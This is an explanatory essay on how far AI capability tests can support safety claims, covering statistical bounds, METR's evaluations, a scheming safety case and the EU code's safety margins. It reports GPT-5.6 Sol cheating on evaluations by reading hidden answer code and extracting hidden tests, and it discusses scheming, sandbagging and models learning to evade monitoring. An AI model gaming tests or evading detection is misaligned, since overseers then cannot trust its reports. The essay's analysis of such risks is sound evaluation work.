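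Clymer and colleagues limit the claim to a "deployment window", during which the model must remain incapable even as it learns or someone modifies it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can control many of the modifications and end the window by withdrawing the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot end the window and has to predict what anyone could add to the model with methods that do not exist yet.

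### The rule of three

Even if all the premises are sound, a clean test result leaves some statistical doubt. The 3/*n* rule for the upper confidence bound comes from the equation (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the chance of a bad outcome in each of *n* independent trials. Taking natural logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

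This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed that nobody had died or suffered complications in their series of keyhole operations. They advised using it for series of more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10 percent and the full calculation gives 9.5 percent.

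The table applies the rule to AI prompts, self-driving cars and aircraft software.

| What is tested | Trials without a bad outcome | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 1,000 prompts | 3 per 1,000 prompts |
| AI model | 1,000,000 prompts | 3 per million prompts |
| Self-driving cars | 275 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Aircraft software | 3 billion hours | 1 failure per billion hours |

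Lowering the threshold takes many more trials than raising the confidence level. A 99 percent bound is about 4.6/*n*, so raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more trials, while a threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. More frequent harms are easier to measure. People report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do.

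Civil aviation has a stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from a single system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But one copy of the software would need to run for over 340,000 years to accumulate 3 billion failure-free hours.

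In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. If the software only just met this target, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method, which starts from what an observer believes before the test. If the observer begins with no relevant knowledge, then after *t₀* hours without failure the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

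*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of surviving the next 9,000. An observer can be more confident only with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a long record with very similar products.

An AI tester can run a million prompts far faster than a car maker can drive test cars millions of miles. But the prompts may not be independent. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, they may give little more evidence than ten trials, and the upper bound would then be about 26 percent. A new version of the model may also behave differently on prompts that the old one handled safely.

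Engineers can often strengthen the evidence that a product is safe by testing it under more stress than it will meet in use, as aircraft makers do when they bend a wing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, because programs fail on particular combinations of inputs and usually no single form of stress brings them steadily closer to failure. A language model may likewise handle 1,000 difficult requests and fail on one that looks easy. The gap between a model's average score and a threshold is therefore a less reliable safety margin than the gap between a bridge's load and its breaking point.

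### When someone chooses the inputs

The rule of three assumes that future requests will resemble the test prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only when a request contains one odd phrase, which appears in one in a billion ordinary requests. A tester who samples a million ordinary requests will almost certainly see no failure and will report an upper bound of 3 per million. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can get dangerous instructions every time and can share the phrase with others.

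A failure rate describes a model's behavior on a particular source of requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models for a tendency to consume excessive computing resources, and the estimated rates varied substantially with both the prompts and the model. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about conventional software, whose reliability in one setting cannot be used to predict its reliability in another.

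Testers can search for weaknesses as attackers do, by studying near misses and adjusting their requests. This finds dangerous abilities better than random sampling does, but it breaks the assumptions behind the rule of three, because the attempts are no longer independent or equally likely to succeed. A clean result then means that a team with certain skills, tools and time did not succeed, and the tester cannot convert it into a probability that a different team will fail.

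### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some researchers get more information from each test prompt by measuring how close it came to producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will produce such an answer, even if it has not done so yet. They then use the highest probabilities to forecast how high the maximum would be in a much larger sample of prompts.

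The method relies on a regular pattern among the prompts most likely to elicit the behaviour. If one prompt in *n* has at least a probability *p* of eliciting it, then −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1 percent chance of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. Between the two, −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more falls of a third bring it to about 2.0, so one prompt in 100,000 should have at least a 13 percent chance, although the tester has tried only 1,000 prompts.

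Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the single most dangerous prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. They assumed that the test prompts came from the same source as later requests and that attackers did not adapt.

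*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examines a different source of rare harm, which is that a model can answer the same prompt in many ways and only a few of the answers may be dangerous. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives dangerous answers more often, then correct for the difference to estimate the original model's rate. They report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Under the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 safe answers from the original model, with no dangerous ones, to bring the upper bound down to that rate.

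Both methods could help a developer judge how often safeguards will fail. They offer less support for an inability argument, because a model that gives a correct and dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts is able to give it. Someone who can recognize the correct answer may get it just by asking repeatedly.

### A trial that did not exclude a doubling

Hong and colleagues avoided many of the problems with written tests by having people do real laboratory work. Completion rates were 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, these rates would be weak evidence for a developer claiming that its model gives novices no useful help.

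The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because the actual success rate without AI was much lower, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, the team fitted the pooled statistical model that put AI's benefit at about 1.4-fold. Its 95 percent interval for a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this one has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, if the model's assumptions are right. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about a 13 percent probability that AI at least doubles the chance of success.

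A trial would need about 1,240 people, eight times as many as took part, to have a 90 percent chance of excluding a doubling with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that AI makes no difference and that 6.6 percent of novices complete the core tasks.

The trial may also have understated what the models could do for more skilled users. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But the automatic filters that normally block dangerous biology questions did not hold participants back, because the developers had switched them off. People who used the models more also did no better at growing cells, which suggests that heavier use alone would not have helped.

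The laboratory tasks were in some ways simpler than the real work, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organizers had simplified the work with DNA. Nine people succeeded, five of them without AI, so the trial can only support a claim about how much the models help. If everyone had failed these simpler tasks, the trial would have strengthened an inability argument. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

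### Three estimates for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

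GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, each counting those attempts differently. The last column of the table applies an invented legal limit of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, to the upper end of each interval.

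| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Below the invented limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | No |

Counting attempts that involve cheating as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model may also be able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

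*V$^3$AST-Bench* has a stricter rule for such cases. If evidence of safety is missing or the system for detecting harm fails, the result is unresolved and the agent gets no credit for being safe. Under that rule, a developer could not use the cheating attempts in METR's test as evidence of inability. A developer with the burden of proof could not then show that the model was below the limit.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This approach is reasonable, but it resembles clearing a medical device by comparing it with an earlier one. The conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence about the other models, and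 the approach would fail if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly.

Catching the model cheating partly reassured METR, which reasoned that OpenAI's monitoring would probably also detect more serious misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought evaluators could not tell whether this had happened by testing a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

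### How reviewers challenged a published safety case

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer does not want. The company argued that its model could not scheme because it lacked a basic awareness of its own situation and could not act as stealthily as the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) tested the argument with three "counter-cases", which give reasons why the evidence might not justify release.

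In one counter-case, reviewers challenged the use of test results to prove that the abilities are absent. They objected that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that the tests of stealth were less independent of each other than their number suggested. They added that in other safety-critical industries, tests of a system's outward behaviour are not enough on their own to justify a high-stakes decision. The counter-case shows which questions the developer would have to answer before someone else could rely on the developer's argument. It is deliberately one-sided, so it does not show that the model could scheme.

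*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworked the same safety case and listed the objections to each part. Two of the safety case's claims about inability relied on the same proxy testing method. The human baseline was so noisy that the result reversed on two of five tasks. Many of the objections would defeat a case that relied on inability alone, but they did less to weaken the reworked version, which relied mainly on monitoring and other controls. According to the paper, there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

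A model that is safe only because of controls may become dangerous if someone steals it or the controls fail, so even incomplete evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability remains useful.

### What a certifier could honestly sign

A certifier could not honestly sign a statement that a model cannot cause a specified harm. The evidence would support a narrower statement, limited to a named version of the model, the tests run, the tools and effort used to elicit the capability, and the date. That statement could give an upper bound for what the tests measured, the number of unresolved results, and the routes to harm that nobody tested. It could also list the changes that would require new tests, such as further training or a new tool.

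For the biology trial, a certifier could write that novices with the leading models of mid-2025 completed the core tasks in a laboratory that supplied the materials about as often as novices without them. The certifier could add that the results did not rule out a doubling of the novices' chance of success with the models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an honest certifier would write that the time horizon test gave no reliable upper limit and that the conclusion depended on other evidence.

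METR made a more confident but still limited claim about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It called the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes. It supported the claim by noting that the model followed the existing trend and had no risk-critical changes in design or training.

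The certificate should also disclose what the developer could control. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

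Certifiers in other industries have long faced pressure to promise more than they can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) paraphrased the aviation industry's approach to software as requiring a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it had been met, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They noted that the proposed safety system for a new British reactor had to be 100 times more reliable than one from 20 years before, but the ability to check such claims had not improved as much. Much larger simulated tests had become possible, which made it more important to know whether the program judging the results could be trusted, a question that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also raised about AI tests.

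Littlewood and Strigini preferred to state openly how much confidence the evidence supports. If that is less than the law requires, the authorities can refuse permission or set a less demanding requirement, at least for the system's first years. They regarded choosing a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

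## The safety margin in the EU code for general-purpose AI

Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must allow for many of these weaknesses in testing. Before releasing a model, they must decide whether its risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case their tests missed something or the model improves later. The code does not set the size of that margin.

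### How a voluntary code gained legal weight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that puts such a model on the market must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

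The safety margin requirement comes from the code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Article 55 itself does not mention a safety margin. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explain that the code stands in for formal European technical standards, which would have taken years. A company can show compliance in another way, but Soder and Prović expect it to face closer scrutiny if it does. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

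CSET says that companies that sign the code receive a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the Act lets companies rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but grants the presumption only for following formal European standards. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also stated that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

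Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now act through its AI Office to demand information, test models and require companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

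### Risk tiers and what the margin must cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with systemic risk. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. The tiers must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, the third draft gave the example of a model that can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organization.

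A signatory can still release a model that reaches a tier if safeguards make the risk acceptable, so it may rely on an inability argument, on safeguards, or on both. It must describe in advance, in a document called its framework, which safeguards it would need at each tier. The signatory decides what counts as acceptable risk, but it must justify that decision.

When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

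- the sources of the risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to elicit the model's best performance, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example if someone circumvents or disables them

The reference to past accuracy could make the margin less arbitrary. If outside testers got scores 10 points higher than the company's own testers did on each of its last three models, the company would struggle to justify a margin of 2 points for the next one.

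The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Necessary" may mean that the margin can be neither smaller nor larger than needed, as "requisite" does in the Clean Air Act. Best practice means what the providers of these models accept as best. If the industry kept small margins, it could therefore cite its own practice to justify them, an excuse that Britain's workplace safety regulator does not accept from employers.

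The code gives no size, confidence level or method of calculation for the safety margin, although it uses numbers elsewhere. For example, it describes the outside attackers that a company's security must withstand as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

### Testing hard enough first

Appendix 3 of the code is meant to reduce the error the margin has to cover. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation to minimize the risk that a model performs below its best because of poor testing or sandbagging.

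The appendix also sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios, and they must use tools like those the model's users are expected to have. A company whose scenarios include a well-funded criminal group therefore can't rely on brief prompting, but one whose scenarios include only amateurs would have less to match. This means the quality of the tests depends partly on how well the company anticipates who might misuse the model.

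Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If a company searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, it can go without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which is in effect a reason for a wider safety margin.

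### An invented example

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each set a tier for cyberattacks at 60 percent on the same test of 100 independent tasks. Each has a model that scores 40 percent. Both allow for sampling error, for under-elicitation, and for six months of improvement through better prompts and tools. All the figures are invented.

The sampling error is the easiest to calculate. With 100 tasks and a score of 40 percent, the standard error is

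√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

A one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound adds 1.645 times this, or about 8 points.

The other two allowances depend on judgment. Alder adds 4 points for under-elicitation, the amount by which an outside team raised the model's score. Birch adds 8, because a second outside team might raise it further. For improvement, Alder adds the 5 points that its previous model gained in the six months after release, while Birch adds the 10 points by which the industry's best score rose over the same period.

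| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 | 40 |
| Sampling error | 8 | 8 |
| Under-elicitation | 4 | 8 |
| Six months of improvement | 5 | 10 |
| Adjusted score | 57 | 66 |
| Below the tier of 60? | Yes | No |

Both companies have plausible reasons for their figures, and the code does not determine which is right. Alder's result is also fragile, because at 99 percent confidence its sampling allowance would rise to about 11.4 points and its adjusted score to just over 60.

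Birch could pass with the same allowances by combining them differently. If it treated all three as independent random errors, it would add the square root of the sum of their squares, √(8² + 8² + 10²), or about 15 points, for an adjusted score of 55. This would be hard to defend, because improvement is expected to go in one direction, so it can't be relied on to cancel out other errors. If Birch added the full 10 points for improvement and combined only the other two this way, its score would be about 61 and it would fail. Even this method is lenient, because under-elicitation also only makes a model look weaker than it is.

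More testing would help Birch a little. If Birch got the same score on about 1,600 independent tasks, the sampling allowance would fall to 2 points, which would lower the adjusted score to the tier of 60. More tasks could not reduce the other two allowances.

Either company could also have chosen a different tier. If Birch had set its tier at 70 percent, it would have passed with the same cautious margin. An official who checked only the size of the margin would miss this, so the AI Office also has to examine why a company chose its tier.

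### Deciding, reporting and updating

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Birch would have to withhold its model, restrict access or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The margin would also have to allow for the failure of any safeguards it relied on. Points on a capability test don't measure safeguard failure, so Birch would need another measure, such as how often skilled attackers get past its filters.

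The measure covers development and internal use as well as sale. However, Henry Papadatos points out in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The code does not cover a model that a company trains and uses solely for its own AI research.

Measure 7.2 requires Alder to explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why it considers the risk acceptable. The report must describe the margin in detail and list the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. One condition Alder might list is anyone scoring 52 percent with the released model, because the sampling allowance alone would then bring the figure to about 60. If this happened, Measure 7.6 would require Alder to update the report. Other grounds for an update include new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model,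 and better testing methods.

A company that deliberately upgrades a model must finish the new assessment before it releases the upgrade. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Six months is therefore a natural period for Alder's allowance for improvement, though the code doesn't require it. The period would be too short if Alder published the model's weights, because it could not withdraw them.

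The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must first send an interim version that includes the justification and the margin. Unlike a drug company, which needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

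### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2 reduces these duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. SB 1047 once allowed a similar comparison, but the EU conditions are stricter. The older "safe reference model" must have been through the full process, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published. The company must also know enough about the older model. The code assumes that it does if the model is its own, but for another company's model only if it has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.

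The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference, or other reasonable ground, that suggests a material increase in risk.

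If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to use independent outside evaluators before release or publish a summary of the model's report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The safety chapter also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in these comparisons, which makes them stricter, but it loosens them by letting companies disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Suppose a reference model and a new model both score 40 percent on 100 tasks. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the new model could be up to about 11 points better at 95 percent confidence. To exclude any increase at that confidence, it would have to score about 29 percent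 or lower. A company that ignored a 1-point increase as minor would be applying a far weaker test than that.

The route also shares a weakness with the American system for medical devices, because models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. This will matter less as newer models outscore them. The code also appears to limit the gradual drift that can occur when each device relies on the one before. A reference model released after the code must have completed the full process, and a model that skipped parts of it arguably has not.

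### What changed between the third draft and the final text

The drafters altered both the margin and its role between March and July 2025.

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tier | One at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without safeguards | One that the model has not reached |
| Size of the margin | "Sufficiently wide" and "representative of empirical uncertainty" | "Appropriate for the systemic risk" |
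| Where the margin applies | Judging whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | Every decision about whether a risk is acceptable |
| Outside standard for the criteria | Endorsed international best practice, or AI Office guidance where available | None in Measure 4.1 |
| Effect on the decision | The comparison with the criteria informs it | The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
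| Comparison route | Only models derived directly from the reference model | Any model that meets the conditions |

The final margin covers more and has firmer consequences. But the earlier wording, "representative of empirical uncertainty", would have required a company to connect the margin to measured error, giving the AI Office a better basis for challenging the margin's size. Alder would have found it harder to justify a 4-point allowance based on one outside team. The final text also dropped the outside standard from the measure, although a recital still says that the code must be read in accordance with AI Office guidance.

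The drafters had worried that too broad a comparison route would create a "big loop-hole". They later broadened the route, but added tests of dangerous capabilities and the requirement for a margin. Before that, the third draft had made companies harder to compare by dropping the second draft's requirement that all signatories use tiers on the same fixed scale. This was meant to give companies more flexibility.

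### How companies describe their margins

Two signatories had published policies with safety margins before the code existed. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set its tests to trigger below the capability level that concerned the company. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", training computation adjusted for improvements in method, and planned to test at every fourfold increase. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind promised tests with "an adequate safety buffer" but did not give its size.

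Both companies have since revised these policies. The early versions used the buffer mainly to allow for growth between rounds of tests, which is only part of what the code requires. Anthropic's figure was easier to check, but a sixfold difference in computation does not correspond to a fixed number of points on a test.

METR (2025) published a template for companies writing a framework under the code, with sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable, similarly safe models and when the company expects to reach higher tiers. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The public may still learn little about individual margins, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate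 systemic risk. CSET criticized this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

### Whether developers choose their own margin

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing the Act using definitions that companies partly write and that are hard to compare. In her view, a company takes a position when it decides what "safe" means or when to stop testing, but no one requires it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. St. Joe Minerals made a similar suggestion about lead when it asked the EPA to state the safe level and the margin separately.

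Papadatos also notes that companies keep a lot of discretion. He would like regulators eventually to set explicit limits on acceptable risk, as they do for aircraft, but thinks this is still difficult because AI risk management is so immature. CSET partly defends the code on the grounds that companies must define their tiers in advance and so can't adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is due.

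The better reply to the critics is that "appropriate" is a legal requirement, and the AI Office can review whether a signatory has met it. The signatory must justify its tiers and explain its margin, and the Office can ask for the underlying records. In the invented example, the Office could ask Alder why one outside team's result was enough, run its own tests on the model, and require further safeguards if it found a serious risk.

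Before releasing a model, a signatory bears the burden of proof and must be satisfied that the risk is acceptable, so inconclusive evidence should count against release. But the burden is on the Commission when it seeks to fine a company for breaching Article 55, because it must find that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Alder would have a reasonable defence, since it based each allowance on some evidence and the code set no figure for it to meet.

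Official guidance could narrow this discretion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for the part of the code on who within a company manages risk. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and turns the result into a checklist. Reading the safety margin provision the same way would probably rule out a token margin, because a margin too small to cover known errors would defeat its purpose, but it would not produce a specific number for the margin's size.

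Some frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk because other models already pose it. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof.

The Commission took its first formal step under the new powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The requests alone did not establish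 any breach, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Reviewing a margin properly requires people who can repeat or criticize the tests behind it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It could then check a developer's allowance for under-elicitation by trying to get a higher score from the same model.

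## What developers do when they cannot rule a capability out

Some AI companies wrote their own rules for inconclusive tests before the EU required a safety margin. Under a precautionary rule, a company that cannot rule out that its model has reached a capability threshold treats the model as if it has and applies the stronger safeguards. The alternative is to keep the ordinary safeguards until someone proves that the model is dangerous.

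Waiting for proof and taking precautions lead to different decisions only when the likely range of a model's ability includes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some test and the model's true ability probably lies between 50 and 66. A company that waits for proof changes nothing, because it acts only if the lower figure is above 60. A company with a precautionary rule adds safeguards, because the upper figure is not below 60. Both companies would add safeguards if the range were 65 to 75, and neither would if it were 40 to 55. They disagree more often when the range is wider, and capability tests usually leave a lot of uncertainty.

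A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is harmless, as SB 1047's exemption did. A company that fails to meet that burden takes on extra duties but can usually still release the model.

### The first precautionary ratings

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition is precautionary because it applies until Anthropic has made that determination, and it includes a safety margin because being just below the threshold is not enough to avoid the higher level.

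Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was applying the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The ASL-3 threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one of the company's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic decided that it could not "clearly rule out" the dangerous capability (quoted in Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries*, 2025). It stressed that it had not established that the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the safeguards if further tests were reassuring.

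Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level up. It also released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the ASL-3 safeguards, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model*.

The new safeguards included filters that block a narrow class of answers about weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy the very large file of model weights unnoticed. Anthropic had started this work early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model did not require ASL-3, but the company expected that a model released soon might.

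OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each type of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, its first High rating for cybersecurity on the same precautionary basis.

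### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, because a Critical rating affects the company's own research as well as its sales. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert advice.

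A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, including during training.

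On 1 September OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra had the capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of V8 much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

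OpenAI went from doubting whether the capability was present to concluding that it was in 25 days, partly because a working attack is direct evidence of an ability. The conclusion still involved some extrapolation, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the examples OpenAI described cover only a few.

OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the capability, so the decision depended on how well the safeguards worked. In a test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59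 percent chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. OpenAI's filters and monitoring would then have to stop the attacker.

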